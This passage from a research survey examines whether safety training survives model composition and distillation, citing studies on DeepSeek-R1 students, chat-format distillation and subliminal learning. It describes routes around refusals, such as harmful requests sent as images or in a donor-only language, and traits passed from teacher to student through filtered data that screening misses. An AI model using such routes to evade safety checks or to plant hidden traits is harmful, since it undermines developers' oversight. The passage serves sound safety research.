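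CALM, short for Composition to Augment Language Models, connects two complete models and freezes both of them. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, designed it for a large general model (the recipient) and a smaller specialist (the donor). Unlike the models in a merge, the two can have different sizes. CALM works as follows:

1. Both models process the same text.
2. At regular intervals, a small trained matrix converts the donor's activations to the size that the recipient uses. If the donor used lists of 2,048 numbers and the recipient used 4,096, this matrix would turn the shorter lists into longer ones.
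3. A trained cross-attention layer compares the recipient's activations with the converted ones and picks out the donor information that seems most relevant. In technical terms, the recipient supplies the queries and the donor supplies the keys and values.
4. The composite adds this information to the recipient's activations and passes the total to the recipient's next layer.
5. The recipient's last layer produces the next piece of text. Both models then process the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

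For the recipient's layer j, the addition in step 4 is

input to layer j + 1 = recipient's activations + cross-attention(recipient's activations, converted donor activations)

Training changes only the conversion matrices and the cross-attention layers. It needs a fairly small set of examples that call for both models' skills.

Bansal and colleagues first tested CALM on a made-up task. They trained the donor to memorise numbers assigned to 25,000 short strings of letters. The recipient could do arithmetic but had never seen the strings. Neither model alone could solve sums written with the strings in place of numbers. After training on examples that used only 20% of the strings, the composite could solve such sums across the whole set. In more practical tests, CALM improved Google's PaLM2-S by up to 13 points on tasks in languages with little training data, and by a relative 40% on generating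 and explaining code.

The composite in the string experiment had a skill that neither model had alone, which makes it a better small-scale example of a sudden jump in capability than a merge that mostly copies the donor's skill. But the team tested only capability, not safety, in all three areas. They argue that CALM preserves existing abilities because it leaves both models' weights intact. That is certainly true if someone disconnects the donor. While the models are connected, though, the recipient's later layers process activations that were not present in its safety training.

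The recipient would probably still detect a plainly harmful request in English, because its early layers process the words as they always did. The risk seems greater for a request in a language that only the donor can process. The recipient's early layers would extract little meaning from the words, and the meaning would enter partway through the model, after some of the layers that normally help it detect harmful requests. The remaining layers might still produce a refusal. In the chat vector experiment, an old alignment update worked well in a newly learned language, which gives some reason for optimism. A direct test would attach a language donor to a safety-trained recipient and give the composite the same harmful requests in English and in the donor's language.

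### Attached image encoders

Language models that accept pictures usually have a separate encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Llama-3.2-Vision joins an encoder to the Llama 3.1 text model through a cross-attention adapter, much as CALM joins two language models. LLaVA, another design, keeps the encoder frozen and trains the language model to use the encoder's output. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) takes the same approach but trains with LoRA, so the language model's original weights stay frozen too.

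When a model's safety training used only text, it did not cover harmful content in images. A request that the model refuses as text may be sent to it as an image of that text, and some safety tests check for this. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals in such models also depend on how the image is attached, and can change with image properties unrelated to the request.

To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers would need to give the same language model the same written requests before and after attaching the encoder, with no safety training in between. Finished products are poor evidence of this effect. Llama-3.2-Vision, for instance, had further training for helpfulness and safety, which could have repaired or hidden any damage from the encoder.

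*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how refusals can fail to extend to a new skill, in this case grounding, which means locating something in a picture instead of describing it. The researchers compared the models' activations for harmful requests with a direction that separates harmful from harmless text. Harmful grounding requests mostly fell near the harmless examples, while questions about the same content extended further towards the harmful ones. The models apparently represented a request to locate something as less harmful than a question about it.

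Additional safety training moved both kinds of request towards the harmful examples. It raised the refusal rate for harmful grounding requests by 76 to 90 percentage points, while over-refusal rose by only 2.3 to 3.5 points. The experiment suggests that a developer who adds a new kind of output should include it in the safety training, because refusals learned for ordinary answers may not extend to it. It doesn't show that grounding weakened any refusals the models already had.

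## Distilling a stronger teacher into a safety-trained student

Merging needs a donor with matching weights, and CALM needs one that runs alongside the recipient. The simplest kind of distillation needs only the donor's written answers, so the donor can be far larger than the recipient or available only as an online service. Researchers call the donor the teacher and the recipient the student. The finished composite is the student alone, with changed weights or an added adapter.

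### Three forms of distillation

The simplest method is to have the teacher answer a set of questions and then fine-tune the student on the answers. Training lowers the loss

loss = −[log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + log q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

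A written answer shows only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. If a developer can also read the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match those. The usual measure of the mismatch at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log[p(v) ÷ q(v)]

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.085, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. The calculation is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens.

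In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it. Training lowers the average, over the student's own answers, of

log q(y | x) − log p(y | x)

This is the same divergence with the two models swapped. It is large when the student often writes text that has a very low probability under the teacher. Training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's answers.

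If every training question is a harmless maths problem, none of these losses measures how the student responds to harmful requests. Two students that solve the problems equally well get the same loss, even if one refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the other explains it. Training can still change refusals, but only as a side effect of updating weights used for both refusals and maths.

The side effect may differ between the methods. Fine-tuning on written answers pulls the student towards the teacher's wording and format, even on problems it could already solve in its own way. Matching probabilities gives the student a target for every possible next token, including those that begin a refusal, but only after harmless questions, where refusing would be wrong. On-policy distillation changes the student little where it already writes what the teacher would, so it might disturb refusals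 less. None of the studies below tests that.

A developer can also distil refusals deliberately by including harmful requests in the training set. However, a teacher that complies with those requests would give the student's refusals a low probability, and on-policy distillation would train the student not to refuse.

### Where the DeepSeek-R1 students started

The best-known distilled reasoning models are the six that the Chinese company DeepSeek released alongside its R1 model in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters. The students are Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists roughly 395,000 maths problems, 211,000 coding tasks, 178,000 general requests such as creative writing and role-play, and a small number of science and logic questions.

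An intermediate version of R1 generated the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. Most of the students' training data therefore came from a teacher that DeepSeek hadn't yet trained for harmlessness, though this would make little difference to maths solutions. The general examples reuse some of the training data for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, and may include some refusals.

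*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares each student with a chat model from the same family. The first part of its benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can identify risky content. The second part tests how the model responds to risky questions. For this part, the paper reports the shares of questions that the model declines ("refused"), handles responsibly, for example by offering positive guidance ("responsible"), and answers harmfully ("harmful"). Each cell gives the chat model's percentage and then the student's.

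| Student | Risk identification | Refused | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
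| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 |
| Average | 76.17 → 74.00 | 60.65 → 59.36 | 55.58 → 50.65 | 5.58 → 3.13 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe, but the averages are less clear because the share of harmful answers nearly halved.

A bigger problem with reading the table as before and after is that five of the six students started from plain pretrained models, although Zhang and colleagues describe all six as derived from the chat models. DeepSeek lists the five starting models alongside the published weights: Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B and 7B, Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B, and Llama-3.1-8B. Only the 70B student started from a safety-trained model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other five rows compare two courses of fine-tuning on the same pretrained model, one by the company that made it and one by DeepSeek. Those five students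 never went through the company's safety training, so they had no refusals from it to lose in distillation.

The 70B row is therefore the only one that tests whether safety survives, and its results are mixed. Risk identification fell by nearly five points, while refusals and responsible answers rose slightly and harmful answers halved. Most of the decline was on questions about discrimination, where risk identification fell from 76.5% to 62.2% and refusals from 25.9% to 19.8%. On questions about violations of values, such as incitement, refusals rose from 72.2% to 81.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both Llama students gained from the Chinese text in the distillation data, because Llama had seen little Chinese before. If so, a better understanding of the questions could have offset some loss of safety in the scores, and results on an English version of the test might be worse.

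They then fine-tuned the six students on about 50,000 more examples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning. Average risk identification rose to 83.1% and harmful answers fell to 1.6%. Reasoning scores changed by only a few points. This suggests that the students had lacked safety examples, and that their reasoning ability did not prevent them from learning to refuse.

### Distillation compared with other reasoning training

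*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making reasoning models. The distillation group contains four of DeepSeek's students, at 1.5B, 7B, 8B and 14B parameters. The supervised fine-tuning group contains s1.1 models, trained on worked reasoning. The reinforcement learning group contains models that learned by trial and error, with rewards for things like correct answers. The researchers compared each group with ordinary chat models and judged the final answers but not the reasoning before them.

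Distillation made almost no difference to average toxicity on neutral prompts. The distilled models scored 20.28%, and the four chat models with distilled counterparts averaged 20.01%. The average for all the chat models was lower, at 17.72%, because it includes Qwen3-4B, which has a very low score and no distilled counterpart. The distilled models agreed with stereotypes in 10.50% of neutral tests, against 4.91% for the chat models.

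The next table repeats this correction for every group, using the results for individual models. Each cell gives two averages in percent, first for the matching chat models and then for the reasoning models. In the ethics test, a model must say whether an action is wrong, and accuracy counts only the questions it answered.

| | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
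| Toxicity, neutral prompts | 20.0 → 20.3 | 24.0 → 41.9 | 9.7 → 31.4 |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompts | 4.5 → 10.5 | 4.8 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 14.4 |
| Ethics: accuracy | 53.4 → 52.5 | 59.6 → 25.7 | 77.5 → 53.3 |
| Ethics: questions refused | 0.7 → 32.0 | 0.5 → 82.7 | 0.0 → 15.8 |

Distillation appears to worsen toxicity and ethics accuracy the least of the three methods, but the comparison can't show that it preserves safety better, because none of its four students started from a safety-trained model. Kini and colleagues describe the s1.1 models as starting from chat models. Their developers reportedly took the reasoning examples from R1, which would make this group distillation too, but with safety-trained students.

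The rise in stereotyping comes almost entirely from the smallest student, DeepSeek's 1.5B model, which went from 16% to 39%. The others went from 2% to 2%, 0% to 1% and 0% to 0%. The 1.5B model probably also explains the rise under reinforcement learning, because DeepScaleR-1.5B, which scored 43%, is a further-trained version of it and has nearly the same toxicity score. The other two models in the reinforcement learning group scored close to zero. A small model with a narrow mathematical background may score badly because it is bad at this test, rather than because its teacher passed on biases.

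#### Why the dimensions differ

These tests measure different abilities, so there is no reason to expect their scores to rise and fall together. The privacy test puts people's email addresses and other personal details into the prompt and then asks for one of them. A model leaks by copying text from the prompt, which instruction-following models do very readily. After three examples in which an assistant gave such details away, chat models leaked 96.5% of the time and distilled models 49.7%. After three examples in which it refused, the rates were 22.4% and 5.1%. Kini and colleagues didn't establish why the distilled models leaked less. They may have become more careful in their reasoning, or just worse at following the pattern in the prompt.

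The distilled models did worse than the chat models, however, on questions about events after a model's training ended. The correct response to these questions is "I don't know", but the distilled models declined only 8% of them, against 25% for the chat models. A likely reason is that DeepSeek kept only correct solutions for the reasoning data, so the students were trained on hundreds of thousands of problems that ended in a definite answer and few, if any, that ended in "I don't know".

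Some of the recorded refusals may be formatting failures. The 1.5B s1.1 model was recorded as refusing every short ethics question when given no examples and none when given five. Examples wouldn't remove a principled objection, so the model probably failed to produce the required words "wrong" or "not wrong" until it had examples to follow.

The result was much worse on harmful requests. Kini and colleagues used adversarial prompts from HADES, a collection that covers subjects such as violence and financial fraud. The chat models responded safely 80% of the time, and the distilled models 20%. HADES and CHiSafetyBench evidently give very different results for the same family of students. Much of CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark, covers discrimination and social values, while HADES includes requests for help with things like malware. In the earlier ReasonAny comparison, DeepSeek's students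 answered between 21% and 46% of the requests in HarmBench, which falls between the results on the other two benchmarks.

### Harmless distillation from safety-trained teachers

A cleaner test of whether safety training survives distillation needs a student that is already safety-trained and distillation data with no harmful material. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using teachers that were also safety-trained. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, using the chat version of each model. They trained only a small LoRA adapter, on 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to those answers and to the KL divergence from the teacher.

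The researchers also varied the prompt template. Chat software normally wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Half of the experiments used this chat format during distillation, and the other half used plain text. All models then took the main safety tests in chat format, as they would in normal use. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers alone, without a teacher.

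These are the harmful-compliance rates on the two broader tests, in percent:

| Student and test | Before | Distilled in plain text | Distilled in chat format | Fine-tuned in chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
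| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in chat format raised harmful compliance in every case and more than tripled it in two. On two narrower collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, compliance rose by 1.5 to 8.3 points. The table omits several of the control's scores on those two collections because they look like fractions printed as percentages. Harmless data and a safety-trained teacher are evidently not enough to preserve a student's refusals.

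Distillation in plain text damaged safety less than distillation in chat format, but it also taught the students less. Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness by how closely a model's wording overlaps with reference answers. Chat format raised Gemma's score from 22.4 to 30.2, while plain text raised it only to 23.6. The pattern was similar for Qwen, and Llama gained about half as much from plain text as from chat format. The researchers doubt that weaker learning explains the better safety, because Llama distilled in plain text was both less useful and less safe on HarmBench than Llama fine-tuned in chat format without a teacher. However, this is a single comparison, and the two models were trained by different methods. A fairer check would be to stop the chat-format training early, when the student is only as useful as the one distilled in plain text, and then compare their safety.

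The protection also depends on whether the prompt includes chat markers. When the researchers repeated SORRY-Bench without them, Gemma answered 19.9% of the requests before distillation and 41.0% after plain-text distillation. Qwen went from 44.9% to 57.7%, slightly more than the version distilled in chat format. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the markers, so training in plain text may partly move the weakness to a format that safety tests usually skip.

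#### The teacher's format and the student's

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and the student different formats on the same examples. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but their figures point more to the combination. These are the rates for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where the original student answered 16.0%:

| | Teacher in plain text | Teacher in chat format |
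|---|---|---|
| Student in plain text | 19.2 | 16.9 |
| Student in chat format | 18.3 | 51.4 |

Chat format for the student alone had little effect. Llama's results on HarmBench were even odder, because safety fell sharply only when the teacher and student formats matched. Its score rose from 12.2% to 29.8% when both used plain text and to 39.8% when both used chat format, but the two mismatched combinations gave 11.4% and 13.4%.

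One possible explanation is that a mismatched teacher's probabilities pull against the reference answers, so the student changes less overall. Gemma fine-tuned in chat format reached 53.2% without a teacher, but only 18.3% with a teacher that read plain text. If this is right, the mismatched students should also have gained less usefulness, which would be easy to check.

The researchers also found the direction in each student's activations that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and measured how far distillation had turned it, with 1 meaning no turn. The figure was between 0.53 and 0.75 after distillation in chat format and at least 0.97 after distillation in plain text. However, Llama's direction barely turned in plain text while its harmful-compliance rate on HarmBench more than doubled, so a nearly unchanged direction doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful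 requests. The harmless prompts in this measurement also came from the dataset used for distillation, so some of the turn might reflect what the students had learned about that dataset.

These results concern a modest gain in general instruction-following. Budathoki and colleagues leave mathematics, code and reasoning for later work, though these are the skills developers most often want when they distil a stronger model.

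### Unsafe teachers, forgetting and longer reasoning

A distilled model could answer harmful requests because its teacher did, because training erased its own refusals, or because long reasoning leads it into unsafe answers. Results from DeepSeek's distilled models don't distinguish between these explanations, but the studies together help to separate them.

R1 was certainly a less safe teacher than it might have been. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, without the external filter the company uses in its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of 1,120 in-house questions in Chinese and English, and DeepSeek-V3 to 17.6%. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, also found R1 more prone to harmful answers than V3. But a teacher can only demonstrate unsafe answers if someone asks it harmful questions, and DeepSeek's examples were mostly maths and code, though a teacher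 may also pass on traits that its answers don't visibly contain. For the five students that started from pretrained models, having too few safety examples is a sufficient explanation.

Forgetting best explains Budathoki and colleagues' results. Their teachers were safety-trained, and fine-tuning in chat format without any teacher also raised harmful compliance in all six rows of their table. The rise was about as large as with a teacher in both Qwen rows and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, but less than half as large in the other three. Llama's harmful compliance on HarmBench, for example, reached 39.8% with the teacher and 22.5% without. In those three rows, the teacher's probabilities added to the rise, perhaps just by making the training more forceful. A student can therefore lose refusals without an unsafe teacher or long reasoning.

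Longer reasoning can make a model look less safe because graders have more text to judge. On HarmBench, again without the filter, R1's safety score was 58% when graders saw only the final answer and 35% when they also saw the reasoning. V3 scored 67%. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so these gaps don't directly measure differences in dangerous advice. On the other five benchmarks, showing or hiding the reasoning changed R1's score by at most slightly more than one point.

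Reasoning might also change the final answer itself. Kini and colleagues split the divergence between a reasoning model and its chat counterpart into two parts:

total divergence = divergence in the reasoning + average divergence in the answer, given the reasoning

Divergence between two models adds up over tokens, so a difference of 0.1 per token contributes 10 over a 100-token answer and 300 over 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The total can therefore be large even if the model, given the same reasoning, would answer exactly as before. The divergence between DeepSeek's 1.5B student and the corresponding chat model was 357 on the toxicity prompts but only 12 on questions about the news. The divergence between the chat model and its own pretrained version was 23 on the toxicity prompts. Kini and colleagues treat these figures as a warning sign, not as evidence of a cause.

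Researchers could measure how reasoning affects safety by training two copies of the same safety-trained student on a teacher's answers to the same harmless problems, including the teacher's reasoning for only one copy. Doing this with both a safer and a less safe teacher would also show how much the teacher's own safety matters. If short answers from the safer teacher reduced the student's safety as much as the other three combinations did, the student's forgetting its safety training would explain nearly all of the loss.

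## What a student takes from its teacher besides the skill

Distilling from a more cautious teacher can make a student less cautious. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use distillation to make three safety-trained models refuse harmful requests in more languages. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested DeepSeek's students.) Their teacher was o1-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which answered only 3.1% of the harmful requests in their test, fewer than any of the students did. In the main run, all three students answered more of these requests after the training than before it.

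The researchers sent o1-mini 28,190 prompts from XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of risk in ten languages. They trained a LoRA adapter for each student on these prompts and whatever o1-mini replied. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 prompts in ten languages, including six that did not appear in the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsense or irrelevant).

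| Student | Harmful compliance before | After training on all replies | Average of repeated runs | After training on simple refusals only | School maths: before | After all replies | After simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

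Gemma's rise was large and appeared in every run, and Qwen's was small but also consistent. Llama's rise disappeared when the experiment was repeated. (The paper prints an average of 12.7% for Llama, but the four runs average 12.4%.) Three of Llama's four runs ended slightly below the starting rate, but the share of safe answers in those runs also fell, from 77% to about 71%, as more answers became invalid.

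Larger students did no better as a group. Harmful compliance rose from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% in Qwen3-14B. The adapter doesn't seem to be the cause, since training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave 19.8% harmful compliance.

### Amplified faults or plain forgetting

Zhang and colleagues think several causes compound each other. One is that distillation amplifies a teacher's small faults, so o1-mini's 3.1% rose in its students. They cite earlier work in which students became more biased than their teachers. Another proposed cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases older abilities.

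Their experiment gives little direct support to amplification. A student that copied o1-mini perfectly would have scored 3.1%, so copying alone can't explain Gemma's 21.6%. Good evidence would be a student that failed on the same kinds of request as its teacher, or one that failed more often after learning from a teacher with more faults. The study used only one teacher, so it couldn't test the effect of more faults. One of its examples counts against amplification. Asked in Korean about sending anthrax by post, o1-mini refused flatly, while the distilled Llama advised the sender on precautions.

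Forgetting explains more of the evidence than the idea that students amplify their teacher's faults. All three students lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points on school maths, which has nothing to do with refusing. Budathoki and colleagues had also seen refusals weaken after harmless fine-tuning with no teacher.

But the rerun in the table shows that forgetting doesn't fully explain the changes in safety. Another model sorted o1-mini's replies into simple refusals (57%), "boundary" replies that stay safe while discussing a sensitive subject in some detail (33%), and neither (10%). Students trained only on the simple refusals lost about as much maths as before, yet Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start. Since safety changed in the opposite direction with a similar amount of forgetting, the content of the replies must matter too. Gemma still became less safe, rising from 5% to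 12%. Forgetting is the better explanation for that rise, because simple refusals contain few faults to amplify.

Zhang and colleagues blame the boundary replies. This seems plausible, because a small student may learn to engage with a sensitive question without learning the judgement that keeps the teacher's answer safe. However, the rerun also removed the 2,734 replies in the "neither" group, which includes any that complied with a harmful request. If o1-mini complied with 3.1% of the training prompts, the students were trained on nearly 900 examples of compliance. In the earlier adapter experiments, a similar share of harmful examples eliminated many of a model's refusals. Imitation of any harmful replies from o1-mini could therefore account for part of the damage, and a rerun that removed only those replies would show how much.

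Some of Qwen's rise in unsafe answers may also come from better language skills. In Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, its unsafe answers increased about as much as its invalid ones decreased. The model had apparently learned to write coherent answers to requests it had previously failed to understand. Llama's invalid answers in Javanese also halved, but its safe answers increased, so a model can become more fluent in a new language without refusing less often.

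### Teachers of different sizes

A single teacher can't show whether a safer one would have done better. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, compared seven, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They trained six chat models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-14B, with a method called deliberative alignment, which distils reasoning about safety as well as the final answer:

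1. Give the teacher a prompt together with the safety rules that apply to it. The teacher writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. Use a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter out examples with unsafe answers.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the student on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't correspondingly safer. Some large, capable teachers worked poorly with particular students, even when both came from the same base model. Pathmanathan and Huang call this the teacher–student alignment gap, and it persisted after further reinforcement learning.

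The filter may explain part of the result. It removes most of the unsafe answers that distinguish a less safe teacher from a safer one, so the remaining training data differs mainly in how the teachers reason and write. Without the filter, the teacher's safety might matter more.

The teacher's size had a clearer effect on usefulness. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from the 1.5B teacher, its performance on maths and general knowledge fell by 48 to 57%. The student was about nine times as large as its teacher, and it probably picked up the teacher's weaker reasoning along with its safety behaviour. Small teachers sometimes produced safer students than large ones did, but with this kind of loss in capability.

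Distilled safety reasoning helped against an adaptive attack that rewrote each request over several turns. Harmful compliance fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B. In the o1-mini study, by contrast, training on a teacher's replies mostly made students less safe. The filtering and the written reasoning could each explain the difference, but the two studies also used different students and tests.

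Pathmanathan and Huang trace many of the remaining failures to the student's original model. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that many requests with an unsafe first answer got safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers were also closer to the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. When the researchers picked the answer whose internal activations least resembled the original model's, harmful compliance fell by an average of 28 to 35% on three tests.

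This suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that distillation only partly replaced the student's old behaviour. Safe answers contain the kind of refusal that the training taught, so they would differ from the original model's predictions anyway. Either way, a student's safety depends on what it was like before distillation, and its teacher's score predicts the result poorly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

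A teacher can also pass on a trait that its answers never mention. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment works like this:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves owls.
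2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the same model on the numbers, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

A student often picks up its teacher's favorite animal, but the size of the effect varies a great deal with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time after training with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, but only 3% of the time after training that changed all its weights.

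Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, explained it informally in an interview with Qureshi (2026). Changing which animal a model prefers slightly changes the numbers it writes, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers partly recreates the change that produced them.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when someone nudges each weight. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, its first training step is

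student's change = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student's weights towards the change that made the teacher prefer owls.

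The result covers only small changes, gives no minimum size for the pull, and doesn't guarantee that the pull affects the owl part of Δ. It also concerns teachers with changed weights, whereas a system prompt changes none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) partly addresses the system prompt case by finding a single direction in the teacher's activations that can substitute for the prompt. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its data eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to a model with no such prompt produced transfer.

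The same algebra suggests a risk for safety-trained students. If the teacher started from the same pretrained model but had no safety training, it differs from the student by K − S, as in the earlier merges, so training on its harmless answers could move the student away from its own safety update. This risk is still theoretical because these studies mostly measure simple preferences, not refusals.

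Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, where they trained thousands of students on numbers from biased teachers, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control model did, and the median rise in that preference among those students.

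| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their general language ability, so even the small figures may overstate the effect in practice. DeepSeek's R1 and its Qwen and Llama students come from different model families, so the effect probably doesn't explain much of those students' behaviour.

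The other forms of distillation can carry a trait between families more easily. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried. The student's training text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured animal words. When the researchers removed those words from the loss in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply. A developer who screens only the text would miss a trait passed through the probabilities.

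Ordinary prose can also pass a teacher's preference to its student. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to its preference. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work that found faint traces of meaning in the remaining answers, which careful readers could often identify. These traces would explain why phantom transfer works between model families. Phantom transfer also resembles real distillation more closely than training on number sequences does.

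#### When the transfer fails

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, was strongest with medium-sized adapters, and depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, they trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. A safety test could miss a trait like this by using a different prompt from the one used in training.

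Feng and colleagues dispute the claim in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, or step size, for LoRA adapters of every size, but small adapters need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. Training all the weights on 500,000 different examples also transferred it strongly. LoRA evidently isn't necessary for the transfer, though the finding that it depends on the prompts still holds.

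Feng and colleagues suspect that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, and that restricting the training favours simple changes. If so, the usual advice to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model could make this particular problem worse. More complicated traits may behave differently. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex bias, the phrase "AI is superior to humans".

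Some students pick up little or nothing of a teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little in two Llama-3 students. Its method could still roughly reconstruct the teacher's hidden prompt from the training data, so the data contained information that the students' training didn't turn into behaviour. One student's failure to pick up a trait is therefore weak evidence that the same data would be harmless for another.

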